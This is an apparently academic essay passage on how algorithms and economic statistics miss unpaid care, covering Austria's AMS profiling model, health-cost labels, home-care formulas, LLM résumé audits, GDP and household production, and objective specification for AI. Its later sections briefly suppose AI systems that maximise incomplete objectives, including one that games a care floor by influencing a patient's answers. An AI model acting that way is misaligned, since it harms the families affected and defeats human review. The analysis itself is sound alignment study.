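People with a short-term chance above 66% went into the high group, people with a long-term chance below 25% went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to the country's equal-treatment ombud, describes the support planned for each group. The high group would get light support and no long courses, because the service thought such courses tended to prolong their unemployment. The middle group would get more intensive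 advice. People in the low group could choose between the service's own advisers and outside centres offering at least twice as much support.

The effect of the care weight therefore depends on where a person starts. In the table, care duties move the woman from the high group to the middle one, where she would get more help. A father with the same record and the same children would stay in the high group and get less.

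At the bottom of the scale, a lower score could limit access to training. The letter says that a few expensive programmes, such as intensive training for skilled trades, would depend on a favourable forecast from an adviser or an outside centre. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site that covered the court case, the low group could use 90–95% of support measures but not the expensive specialised training. A woman whose care duties lowered her score below 25% might therefore have been denied a course that would have improved her prospects.

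Among people with complete records, only 5% of women and 3% of men fell below the low threshold when they first registered, while 21% of women and 39% of men cleared the high one. The remaining 74% or so of women and 58% of men were in the middle. Across all its clients, the AMS found women under-represented in the low group as well as the high one, partly because its models for the long-term unemployed added to women's scores instead of subtracting from them.

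### Describing the labour market

The service defended the model by saying that it described the labour market and did not judge anyone. "The algorithm reflects the real situation on the labour market," its spokeswoman told Jungle World, a German weekly. Kocher (2021), then Austria's labour minister, told parliament that the system did not award points for personal data. AMS explained in its letter that it counted care duties only for women because its tests had found that these duties affected unemployed women's later employment but not unemployed men's.

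This accurately describes what the model does, and the equation's largest weight supports it. People who had registered as unemployed in at least three of the previous four years gained 1.98, probably because many were seasonal workers whose old employers would soon take them back. That weight makes sense in a forecast, though it wouldn't in a measure of merit. The AMS also reported that at least 80% of the people it forecast to find work quickly did so. It found that the scores matched advisers' own assessments in three cases out of four. Where they differed, the advisers tended to be slightly more pessimistic, so human judgement alone might not have treated carers any better.

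The model was less accurate in the one outside test with individual data. Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the version for young adults and applied it to job seekers under 25 in Vienna. They set aside 30% of their 678-person dataset for testing, and the model classified 67% of that test group correctly. Only half of the people it put in the high group found work in time, so putting nobody in that group would have been just as accurate.

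In that test, a good score was not always good for the person who got it. Young women in the sample found work more often than young men, and the model exaggerated the difference. Achterhold and colleagues found that, among people who did not find work, the share wrongly placed in the high group was 19 percentage points larger for women than for men. Those women would have missed out on support they needed. The test set had only about 200 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

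Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not explain why a mother had no job after seven months. An employer may have turned her down because of her children, she may have had no nursery place, or she may have preferred to stay at home with a sick child. The first case calls for enforcing the law and the second for childcare, while the third may not be a problem at all. The label records all three as the same failure, and more years of employment records would not change that.

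### Five years in court

The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS could find a proper legal basis. The authority argued that no law specifically allowed this kind of profiling and that hurried advisers might simply adopt the scores. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December because advisers made the final decisions.

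The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), then set that judgment aside. It relied on a European Court of Justice ruling on credit scores from earlier that month, which held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it largely determines what happens next. An adviser's formal right to disagree was therefore not enough, and the lower court had to establish how much the scores influenced the advisers in practice.

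On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers interviewed every job seeker, were trained in what the model left out, and could change a score without the software changing it back. The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

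The AMS had already deleted the whole system in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered storing the data, losing work worth about €2.5 million. Eurofound nevertheless describes the ruling as support for continued use. After the ruling, AMS head Johannes Kopf said that the service would not revive the system and that "today one would probably use AI", according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. The litigation was about data protection, so it did not settle whether an agency may lower a woman's score because she looks after someone.

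### Health spending as a label for need

The best-known case of an algorithm trained to predict the wrong thing comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that chose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost.

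The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for the hospital to select them automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

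Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the bias came from the choice of label, not from faulty cost data or arithmetic, by training new models on the same records with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the software's maker, they then tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut their measure of bias by 84%.

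The study did not look at unpaid care, so applying it to families is an inference. Suppose two frail men each need 40 hours of help a week. One buys all 40 hours from an agency, while the other buys only 10 because his daughter provides the other 30. A model trained on spending would score the second man's need at a quarter of the first man's, and every extra hour his daughter gave would lower his score. The lower score would make him less likely to get a visiting nurse and his daughter less likely to get a rest.

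A low prediction of a patient's costs might be right for some purposes, and is wrong only when someone uses it as a measure of need. For example, if an unpaid carer keeps the patient out of hospital, an insurer that wants to prevent hospital bills has less to gain by sending a nurse.

Changing the label to a count of chronic conditions would help the second man but not entirely solve the problem. Both men would get the same score if they had the same diagnoses, so the score would omit her care instead of counting it against him. If she hurt her back and could no longer lift him, his need for paid help would quadruple, but his diagnoses, and therefore his score, would stay the same.

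### Home-care hours and help from relatives

A home-care assessment can record unpaid care, which medical bills omit, because an assessor can ask who provides the care. In the United States, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that states run under federal rules, pays for help at home for many frail and disabled people on low incomes. Several states have used formulas to set the amount of help.

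Washington State's rules for its assessment software, CARE, show how help from relatives can enter the calculation. In the version that the state used for years, the software first assigned a person a base number of hours, *B*, according to their condition. An assessor then recorded how much of each task somebody already did unpaid. A task that nobody helped with scored 1, a task that relatives fully covered scored 0, and a partly covered task scored something in between. With *A* as the average of these scores, the person received

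hours = *B* × (1 + 2*A*) / 3

Suppose a man has a base of 120 hours a month and needs help with bathing, dressing, cooking and shopping. If nobody helps him, he gets all 120. If his daughter does all the shopping and somewhat more than half the cooking, the four tasks score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.625, and he gets 90 hours. If she does all four tasks, he gets 40.

The formula thus deducts two-thirds of the share of need that relatives cover. There is a strong case for some deduction, because budgets are limited and a man with no family needs paid care hours more than a man whose daughter cooks for him. But the deduction treats the daughter's help as free, since it is the same whether she lives next door and enjoys cooking or gave up her job to do it. Federal rules require unpaid help in a care plan to be voluntary, so in principle she can tell the assessor that she will do less,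 and her father's hours should rise. However, she is in a weak position to say this if she would never leave him hungry.

Courts have objected when states assumed unpaid help instead of asking about it. Washington used to cut paid care hours by about 15% for anyone who lived with their paid carer, reasoning that the carer would cook and clean for the household anyway. In *Jenkins v. Department of Social and Health Services* (2007), the state's supreme court struck down the rule because it reduced people's hours without assessing their individual needs. In *Samantha A. v. Department of Social and Health Services* (2011), the same court rejected automatic cuts for disabled children based on their age and whether they lived with their parents. The state moved towards judging shared tasks case by case, and the rulings still allowed it to deduct hours for help that relatives actually gave.

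In other cases, the faults had little to do with families. Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with a formula in 2016, and some severely disabled people lost many of their hours of help. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018, in The Verge) describes a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Litigation revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly. In 2018 a state judge blocked the formula because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of it, and the state later switched to a method that adds up time task by task.

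Poor data undermined the formula Idaho used to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The formula's builders had discarded about two-thirds of the records they started with because of errors and gaps. A federal court held in 2016 that the budgets were too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to fair procedure, and Idaho agreed in a settlement to build a new tool.

Fixing the errors in Arkansas and Idaho would give a more accurate count of the hours of care a person needs. The decision rule would still depend on a choice about how many of those hours a daughter should provide without pay, which was the issue in Washington.

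### Language models and a gap in a résumé

Employers now use language models to screen job applications, and time out of work to care for someone shows as a gap on almost any résumé. Human recruiters hold such gaps against applicants. For *From Opt Out to Blocked Out* (2018), the sociologist Kate Weisshaar sent American employers fictitious applications from parents with similar qualifications. About 15% of the parents with current jobs got a positive reply, compared with about 9% of those who had lost their jobs and about 5% of those who had stopped work to look after their children. The last two groups had gaps of the same length, so the difference between them came from the reason for the gap. Mothers and fathers did about equally badly.

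A model trained to imitate those employers would learn to rank a laid-off parent above one who had stayed at home. Its training labels would accurately record which applicants employers called back, but not which ones would do the job well.

Whether general-purpose language models behave this way is much less clear, because most audits change the applicant's name and leave the work history alone. *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) is an early exception. The researchers asked three chatbots whether résumés suited a given type of job, then added details such as a gap for parental leave. Names that suggested race or gender made little difference. The parental gap changed Claude's answers most often and ChatGPT's less often, while Google's Bard was largely unaffected. More testing is needed to measure any penalty today,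 because all three models are long out of date and a changed answer could be an error for or against the applicant.

Newer results are more favourable, though they come from a different kind of test. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the statement that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well as one without, and with the opposite statement. All ten leaned towards equal performance, and most did so about as strongly for both wordings. Mistral Large, for example, averaged 0.94 on a scale where scores above zero favour the candidate with the gap.

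A model can agree with that principle and still rank a carer lower when comparing 50 résumés, just as a manager can. The gaps were also unexplained, so the answers don't show whether a model would rate a gap spent caring for a parent above or below one caused by losing a job. The answer the models agreed on may also be wrong. The study reports no known published research that directly tested whether people with gaps perform as well once hired.

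The best recent evidence on actual screening comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which gave 14 models pairs of résumés under names typical of Black and White Americans, with 24,024 paired job postings for each model. Every model released since 2024 either treated the two alike or favoured the Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. Developers may have deliberately reduced racial bias after years of audits for it. Career gaps have received far less scrutiny, so the result may not hold for carers.

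A researcher could use the same design but keep the name fixed and give one résumé in each pair two years of caring for a parent. Comparing that résumé with one showing unbroken employment would measure the whole penalty, and comparing it with one showing two years of unemployment after a layoff would isolate the part that comes from care. With as many pairs as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used, the test might detect differences of half a percentage point.

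The effect of such a difference would depend on how the employer uses the scores. Suppose a model gives each of 200 applicants a score out of 100 and deducts one point for an employment gap spent caring for someone. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, very few carers would miss an interview because of the deduction. If it interviews only the top five, and the best 20 applicants are within a point of each other, the deduction could exclude every carer among them.

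## Work that moves between the paid and the unpaid economy

When a woman who has spent two years nursing her father takes a paid job, GDP rises, with nothing subtracted for the unpaid work she gives up. Suppose the job adds $40,000 a year to GDP while the value of her unpaid work falls from $30,000 to $18,000. GDP then overstates the gain by $12,000. If she loses the job and goes back to doing everything at home, GDP overstates the loss by the same amount.

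In Pigou's example, one housekeeper's work crosses the production boundary. Sometimes the work of millions of people crosses it in the same direction at once, and the error then affects national growth figures.

### Women's paid work and measured growth

Coyle (2026) writes in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* that official growth figures for countries such as Britain and the United States rose in the 1970s and 1980s partly because married women were doing more paid work.

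Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, give figures that show the size of the effect in the United States:

| | 1965 | 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $742 billion | $20,894 billion | 28.1-fold |
| GDP plus household production | $1,020 billion | $26,211 billion | 25.7-fold |
| Household production relative to GDP | 37% | 25% | |

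Inflation accounts for much of the growth in both totals, so the useful comparison is between their growth rates. GDP grew by 6.3% a year and the wider measure by 6.1%, a difference that compounds to almost 10% over 55 years.

Bridgman doubts that families simply began buying what they used to make, because households still supply most of the cooking, cleaning and transport that Americans consume. Households' share of food services and accommodation fell only from 71% to 67% between 2003 and 2024. Market services grew mainly in fields such as health care, where households never produced much of the total.

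Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) point out in *AI, household time, and productivity* that services which can replace household work, including childcare, home health care and restaurants, grew from about 11% of US non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. Restaurants also feed tourists and office workers, however, and a growing industry can still be small compared with the work families do for themselves.

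GDP can overstate growth even if families buy no replacement for the unpaid work they give up. When a woman takes an office job and stops ironing, statisticians add her office work but don't subtract the ironing. How much they should subtract is harder to say, because machines took over some housework. Coyle and colleagues credit washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators with giving women time for both leisure and paid work. If a machine did the laundry, the family still had clean clothes, so subtracting all the hours once spent on it would overstate the loss.

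The error is largest for families with little money. *The Shrinking Cushion of Unpaid Care* (Gautham and Folbre, 2026) compares US households' market income with their income including unpaid work, valued at a housekeeper's wage. Between 1965 and 2018, the market income of households at the 10th percentile rose by 29%, but their income including unpaid work fell slightly. The gap between them and households at the 90th percentile grew by 40% in market income and by 66% when unpaid work is included.

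Unpaid work makes up a larger part of poor families' living standards, so they lose proportionally more when they do less of it. Single parents were hit particularly hard because the welfare reforms of the 1990s required more work and counted only paid activities as work. The exact figures depend on the housekeeper's wage in each year. If that wage rose slowly, the estimated value of cooking and childcare would have lagged even if a family did as much of both as before.

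### Household work in recessions

In a recession, people who lose their jobs often do more at home. GAO notes that the fall in output during the COVID-19 recession was smaller when economists included household work. Bridgman and colleagues estimate that this work rose from 300 billion hours in 2019 to 308 billion in 2020. In their inflation-adjusted figures, GDP plus household production fell slightly, much less than GDP alone.

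Most of this cushion came from valuing each hour at a higher wage. The pay of household workers, which BEA uses to value unpaid work, rose from $10.93 an hour in 2019 to $12.71 in 2020. Multiplying hours by pay gives $3.28 trillion for 2019 and $3.91 trillion for 2020. At the 2019 wage, the extra hours would have added only $87 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP, so the higher wage explains roughly 85% of the increase. Adjusting for inflation removes little of that, because Bridgman and colleagues used a price index for all services, which rose only a bit faster than prices in general.

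They suggest that people stuck at home may have valued a clean house or a babysitter more, but acknowledge that the pandemic disrupted the market for household workers. Average pay could also have risen because the lowest-paid cleaners and nannies lost their jobs first. The evidence that household work softened the recession is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it did so.

Household production did not offset the fall in GDP in this way during the Great Recession of 2008–2009, because total household hours stayed flat and household workers' pay fell slightly. Bridgman and colleagues attribute the difference in hours to who lost their jobs. Women's employment rate fell by 3 percentage points in 2020, compared with 1 point in the earlier recession. Women without jobs do about 9 hours a week more household work than employed women, while for men the gap is about 5 hours. GDP therefore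 exaggerates the fall in total production most when women lose work.

Adding household production corrects that error but can understate how bad a recession was for people. If a woman loses her job and spends the extra time on housework, the wider measure counts her housework as partly replacing her lost output, even if she wanted to keep the job.

### Care that institutions shift to families

The school and day-care closures of 2020 moved care from institutions to families. Between May and December, parents of children under 13 reported an hour more secondary childcare per day than a year earlier, when they had reported about five hours per day. That adds more than 200 hours per parent, or over five full-time working weeks. Bridgman and colleagues consider the increase modest, given how many schools had closed. Time spent on childcare as a main activity hardly changed among women with jobs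 or among women without them, but the total rose because more women were out of work.

The household account excludes secondary childcare, so it left out almost all of the extra supervision. About a fifth of that supervision took place during tasks such as cooking, and the account counted only the task. Interviews stopped for some weeks that spring, and Bridgman and colleagues assumed that people spent their time in those weeks as they did in the weeks with data. The figures are therefore partly guesswork for the period when families had the least time to prepare.

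Hospitals similarly shift care to families when they discharge patients earlier. If a man goes home two days sooner and his daughter changes his dressings, the hospital's cost per patient falls. An AI system that scheduled discharges to save bed-days would count both days as savings, even if she had to take them off work. AARP reports that 57% of family carers now provide high-intensity care, which can include wound care and injections as well as help with bathing and dressing. It links the heavier demands to more chronic illness and to care moving into homes, but the figure doesn't show how much of this work hospitals used to do.

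### From paid experts to chatbots

According to Coyle, digital technology has mostly moved work from the paid economy into the home. People plan their own holidays, do their own banking and scan their own groceries. Some of this saves them trouble, but self-scanning also saves the shop wages because customers do the work.

AI could move much more work into the unpaid economy. In Coyle's example, a British solicitor might charge £12,000 to obtain probate and administer a dead parent's estate, while a chatbot can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free. If a family does the work this way, GDP records up to £12,000 less in legal services, even though the estate is still settled. The family will probably offset some of that loss by spending part of the savings on something else. The family's own hours don't enter GDP, and BEA's *Research Spotlights* notes that the national accounts don't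 consistently include free AI services.

Coyle and colleagues point out that an innovation can appear to reduce productivity when it moves activity into the household, because official figures measure only market activity well. An AI system that aimed to raise measured output would have an incentive to keep a family paying a solicitor for work it could do itself.

### What people ask Google's AI about

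The largest study of AI use at home is *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products over two weeks in April 2026. Software removed identifying details, grouped similar conversations and matched the groups to standard categories. Conversations outside work were matched to the activity codes of the American Time Use Survey. A father's question about a baby who won't sleep could therefore count as childcare at home rather than as evidence about a paid occupation.

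About 10 million of the interactions were conversations in the Gemini app and Google's AI Mode, and over 86% of those had nothing to do with paid work. Comparing American users' conversations with time diaries shows where people turn to AI most:

| Activity | Share of AI conversations compared with share of diary time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic obligations | Almost 20 times as large |
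| Professional and personal care services | More than 7 times as large |
| Education | About 5.8 times as large |
| Consumer purchases | Almost 3 times as large |
| Caring for household members | Smaller |
| Eating and drinking | About 18 times smaller |

Coyle and colleagues describe the gap for government tasks as several orders of magnitude, but a factor of 20 is only slightly more than one order of magnitude. Coyle, who advised on the project, cites an estimate that Americans spend six working days a year on government bureaucracy. She argues that governments have used AI more to save themselves money than to save citizens time.

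The ratios compare conversations with minutes, so they don't show how much time AI saves. Someone might ask ten questions about a passport form in five minutes, then spend three hours with a toddler without asking any. Care also involves physical work that a chatbot can't do. Some care may also appear under other headings. If a daughter looking after her father asks how to claim a disability benefit for him, the software could reasonably classify her question as government services.

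Iscenko and colleagues also estimate what AI might be worth to households. The average American spends 17.8 hours a week on what they define as productive household tasks. If AI saved 0.5% of that time, it would free about five minutes a week. At $12.02 an hour, a replacement wage from BEA's household account, this would be worth $56 a year per person, or $14.9 billion for all American adults. Saving 5% would be worth about $149 billion.

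Those savings rates are assumptions. Iscenko and colleagues say there is no definitive evidence on how much time AI saves at home, and their logs don't show whether a conversation helped anyone. The result spans a tenfold range because the assumed rates do. The wage matters less, since using $17 would raise both ends of the range by about 41%. The study's summary also gives about $100 billion for half an hour saved each week, but the same wage and population give $84 billion.

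### Where the time went

Browsing records give better evidence, because they show what people did before and after they began using a chatbot. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used data from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. Simply comparing people who used ChatGPT with people who didn't could mislead, because someone who has just lost a job may start using it to write cover letters and also spend more time online. The job loss, rather than ChatGPT, would then explain the extra time online.

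Blank and colleagues instead used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how useful ChatGPT would be to that household. A language model listed five main activities for each website and judged which ones ChatGPT could help with. A household counted as more exposed if it spent more of its time on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five, such as Wikipedia and homework sites. The main analysis covered 42,886 households and compared more exposed households with less exposed ones of similar age and income in the same area.

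Households one standard deviation higher in exposure were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. From 2022 to 2024, their leisure browsing grew by about 4% relative to less exposed households, but their time on productive sites, such as those for shopping, schoolwork and job hunting, did not. If the whole difference came from the extra 2.5% of households that took up ChatGPT, those extra households' leisure browsing must have risen about 4.5-fold, with a margin of error from about 1.1-fold to 18-fold.

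The method also magnifies any other difference between the two groups of households. For example, a family whose teenager did a lot of homework online in 2021 might browse differently by 2024 because the teenager had left school. Blank and colleagues reduced this risk by controlling for the types of site each household used. They found no significant difference between the two groups' trends in the year before ChatGPT's release.

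Researchers who studied browsing data conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and that people spent the saved time on leisure. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than among similar people who never used it. This suggests that ChatGPT users relied on it mainly for chores and study.

But the records don't show the saving itself. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, stayed about the same while total browsing rose, so the extra leisure browsing can't have replaced productive browsing. It must have replaced something the data don't cover, perhaps television, sleep, phone browsing or time with family.

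Blank and colleagues infer the time saved from a model. They use rainy weather, which keeps people indoors and online, to estimate how people divide extra browsing time. When total browsing rises by 1%, leisure browsing rises by about 1.4% and productive browsing by 0.9%. Given how much leisure browsing grew, productive browsing should have almost tripled, but it didn't grow. Under the model, the shortfall comes from greater efficiency, which implies that people got 76% to 176% more done per hour and so needed 43% to 64% less time for a given task. Anything else that raised only leisure browsing would also appear as an efficiency gain.

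Output can also fail to reflect time saved in paid work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports from a survey of Korean workers that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8%, but that workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. They mostly spent the saved time on leisure during working hours. An objective based on output would give that leisure no value.

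### How much housework machines could do

Forecasts that include robots predict much larger time savings. In 2023, Ekaterina Hertog and colleagues estimated that automation could save 50–60% of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work. Iscenko and colleagues cite this as a forecast for the near future. The estimate covers housework and care in Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the reference in *Why Automate This?* (2025), a study of people's desire for robotic automation. If the same share applied to the 17.8 hours in Google's study, the average American would save 9 to 11 hours a week, at least ten times the largest saving Iscenko and colleagues assumed.

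Google's own assessment of present technology is far more cautious. A classifier labelled about 82% of the detailed activities in the American time-use codes as impossible to automate with current capabilities. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, which is a share of time rather than of activities and includes future robots. Both figures describe what machines could do, but people may not want machines to do all of it, such as reading a child a bedtime story, even if they would gladly give up the laundry.

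Automation on this scale would also distort the household account. Suppose a woman spends two hours a week cleaning. At $17 an hour, BEA's method would value that work at $34. She then buys a robot that cleans just as well, at a weekly cost of $3 in wear. The value added by cleaning falls from $34 to $3, though the house is as clean as before and she has two hours to herself. The account shows the saving as a loss of production because it values work by its inputs.

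### Saved time, added burden and lost company

Suppose a daughter's week with her frail father changes by three hours, for one of three reasons. At $17 an hour, the main sources of data would show the following:

| What happens | GDP | Household account | Her time diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free chatbot handles his paperwork, so she spends three hours less on it | No direct change | Falls by $51 | Less unpaid work |
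| He pays for a companion app, and she spends three hours less looking after him | Rises by the price of the app | Falls by $51 | Less unpaid work |
| A hospital sends him home early, and she nurses him for three hours more | May fall if the hospital spends less | Rises by $51 | More unpaid work |

The household account records the chatbot and the companion app as equal losses, although the chatbot spares a woman a chore and the app may leave her father lonelier. It records the early discharge as a gain. GDP rises only with the companion app. A system that maximised either figure could easily favour the wrong change.

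Chat logs don't settle the question, because they might show a daughter asking about a benefit form or her father chatting late at night, but not whether she finished sooner or whether he would otherwise have phoned her. Browsing records show that people spent more time on games and other leisure sites, but not whom they spent less time with.

Time diaries are more useful because they separate paperwork from hands-on care and usually record who else was present. But if diaries showed people spending less time together, that wouldn't prove AI was the cause. Coyle and colleagues report that Americans spent less time on social communication over the two decades to 2024, and ChatGPT didn't exist for most of that period.

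Researchers could get better evidence by randomly giving some families an AI assistant and collecting diaries from all the families before and after. They would need to interview both the daughter and her father, since she might be relieved to have three free hours while he missed her company. They can't make that comparison with the American Time Use Survey, because it covers only one person in each household.

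## Whether a value specification can include nonmarket goods

If an AI system's score leaves out the hours a daughter spends caring for her father, its developer could include them, since national accountants already publish values for unpaid work. The developer could also require a minimum amount of care, revise the objective whenever care declines, or describe in words what people value.

A small example is enough to compare the first three remedies. A family has 12 hours a day to divide between paid work and care. Each hour of paid work produces one unit of market output, *m*, and each hour of care counts as one unit of care, *c*, so *m* + *c* = 12. The true value of the family's day is 2√*m* + 2√*c*, so each extra hour of either adds less than the hour before. The best split is six hours of each, worth 9.80.

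### A price for care

Suppose the developer takes a value for care from a satellite account and tells the system to maximise *m* + *p* × *c*, where *p* is the weight on an hour of care. If *p* is below 1, even at 0.99, every hour moved from care to paid work raises the score, so the system moves them all. The family ends up with 12 hours of paid work and no care, worth 6.93. If *p* is above 1, the family ends up with only care, also worth 6.93. If *p* is exactly 1, the correct rate of exchange at the best split, every split scores 12, so the score does not distinguish the best split from the worst.

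Published values for an hour of care could easily fall both above and below the output from an hour of paid work. In the Canadian data, an hour of adult care is worth $17.25 at a cleaner's wage and $26.81 at the average full wage of people like the carer. If an hour of paid work adds $22 to output, a system would send the daughter to work all day using the lower figure and keep her at home using the higher one.

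A perfectly accurate price wouldn't solve this. Suppose the family now does nine hours of paid work and three of care, which makes its day worth 9.46. Care is scarce, so one more hour of it is worth as much as 1.73 hours of paid work, and suppose the account gives exactly that figure. The account's price would then predict these gains in the value of the family's day:

| Hours moved from paid work to care | Predicted gain | True gain |
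|---|---|---|
| One | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Nine | 2.20 | −2.54 |

The price of an hour of unpaid work is a good guide to the effect of moving one hour, so an economist can use satellite values with some confidence to compare two small policies. A system that maximises the same sum will keep moving hours after the first, and by the ninth the price is a very poor guide.

A developer could change the shape of the formula. If the objective used square roots, as true value does, but gave care half its proper weight, the system would choose 9.6 hours of paid work and 2.4 of care. That day is worth 9.30, just 5% below the best, whereas the straight-line formula with the same half weight leads to a day worth 29% less than the best. The shape of the formula therefore matters more here than the exact weight.

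Satellite accounts don't show how the value of care changes with each additional hour. They multiply every hour by a wage, so the first hour of care for a frail man counts the same as the tenth. Researchers could try to estimate the change by asking people how much money they would accept to give up one hour of care, then two, and so on, but many people would refuse any sum for the last hour.

### A floor under care

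A minimum amount of care needs no price. If the developer tells the system to maximise output but never let care fall below four hours, it chooses eight hours of paid work and four of care. That day is worth 9.66, only 1.4% less than the best. The floor doesn't have to be very accurate either:

| Minimum hours of care | Hours of paid work | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6.93 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.15 |
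| 4 | 8 | 9.66 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.80 |
| 8 | 4 | 9.66 |
| 10 | 2 | 9.15 |

Any floor between two and ten hours achieves at least 93% of the best possible value, whereas a fixed price that is 1% too low can fail completely.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, by Daniel O'Neill and four colleagues, makes a broader case for thresholds. They want AI to satisfice, which they define as meeting several thresholds without pushing any single objective to the extreme. Exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another, so extra income can't make up for a shortfall in health. Their model is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth with a minimum for each social need and a maximum for each kind of environmental damage. Ruan similarly treats value as "non-compensatory at critical thresholds" and keeps prices and GDP as partial signals.

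A floor protects only the hours of care below it. If the family started with six hours each of care and paid work, a system that maximised output above a four-hour floor would cut care from six hours to four. It would give no value to care above the floor, and once care reached the floor, it would not trade away another minute for any amount of output. O'Neill and colleagues try to avoid this by ruling out the extreme pursuit of any one goal, but a developer would still have to decide how much paid work counts as extreme.

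Floors can also hurt people who have little time. A single parent with five hours to divide would spend one on paid work and four on care, worth 6.00, whereas an even split would be worth 6.32. With three hours, the parent couldn't meet the floor. Adding a minimum income would help some families, but others couldn't meet both minimums.

O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide together what is "enough", and suggest citizens' assemblies. That could work for a national minimum, such as a right to paid leave, but an assembly can't settle how much time a particular daughter owes her father. He may want six hours when she can give three. A minimum for his care could trap her at home unless someone else is allowed to provide the rest. Ruan says that before people can measure value this way, they must specify, among other things, thresholds and a legitimate way of deciding, but leaves the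 actual numbers to later work.

A system could also meet the floor without providing the care it was meant to protect. If the rule covers the average family, one household with eight hours of care and another with none would satisfy a four-hour floor, though their days would be worth 8.29 on average, instead of 9.66 if each had four hours. If the rule counts supervision, the daughter could satisfy it by answering work emails beside her father's bed for four hours. Asking him whether he felt looked after would catch this, unless the system learned to influence his answers.

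### Revising the objective along the way

The first two remedies fix the objective in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising an incomplete objective can drive everything it omits to its minimum. They also studied what happens when a person can change the objective. At regular intervals, the person reviews everything that has happened so far and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off.

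The person chooses what to include by its sensitivity, which is the value that a little more of it would add, divided by the resources it would use. When the family does nine hours of paid work and three of care, the sensitivity of paid work is 0.33 and that of care is 0.58. If the objective has room for only one of them, it should be care. How well this works depends on how far the system moves before the next review:

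| Hours moved between reviews | What happens | True value, starting from 9.46 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Care rises to four, five and then six hours, and the person stops there | 9.80 |
| Five | Care jumps to eight hours, then back to three, and so on | Alternates between 9.66 and 9.46 |
| Seven | Care jumps to ten hours, then back to three, and so on | Alternates between 9.15 and 9.46 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves matters at every step, but only under several conditions. Each additional unit of a good must add no more value than the one before it and use at least as many resources. The system must waste nothing it takes from the goods the objective omits. The person must know which goods are most sensitive, review the system often enough to keep up with its speed, and keep the power to change or stop it.

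Without the efficiency condition, a system could destroy a large amount of care for a tiny gain in output before anyone could react. A person who wanted to guard against the worst case would then have to switch the system off immediately.

Even when all the conditions hold, progress can stop short of the best outcome. If the objective can include two goods, the guarantee ends when the three most sensitive goods are equally sensitive, even if the family still has too much of a fourth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a different rule leads to the best outcome. At each review, the person includes the most and the least sensitive goods, and the system holds everything else constant. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and partly unknown set of things.

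Slow data is the main practical obstacle. American Time Use Survey results come out once a year, while a company can change the schedules of thousands of workers overnight. Frequent review is much more realistic at home than for a whole economy, because a daughter who uses a household assistant may notice within a week that she has barely seen her father. Review also can't undo some errors. If a system schedules a daughter for overtime during the last months of her father's life, improving its objective the next year won't restore the time they lost together.

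### Whose goals the system serves

The interactive model has one human with one set of values, but a family or hospital has multiple people. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two goals that are often conflated in discussions of AI. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

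In one example, a man named Ted builds software to screen résumés and removes race from the data to prevent bias. The software infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, so it fails at direct alignment. In the other, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network but also polarises them politically. The system does what Mark wants but fails at social alignment.

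Hospital software that frees beds by discharging patients early could fail like Mark's system. The software serves the hospital well, but a daughter who misses work to nurse her father bears a cost that the hospital doesn't pay, which economists call an externality. A better description of the hospital's goals wouldn't help her, because the hospital may not share her goals. She needs a rule that makes the hospital count her time, or a right to refuse.

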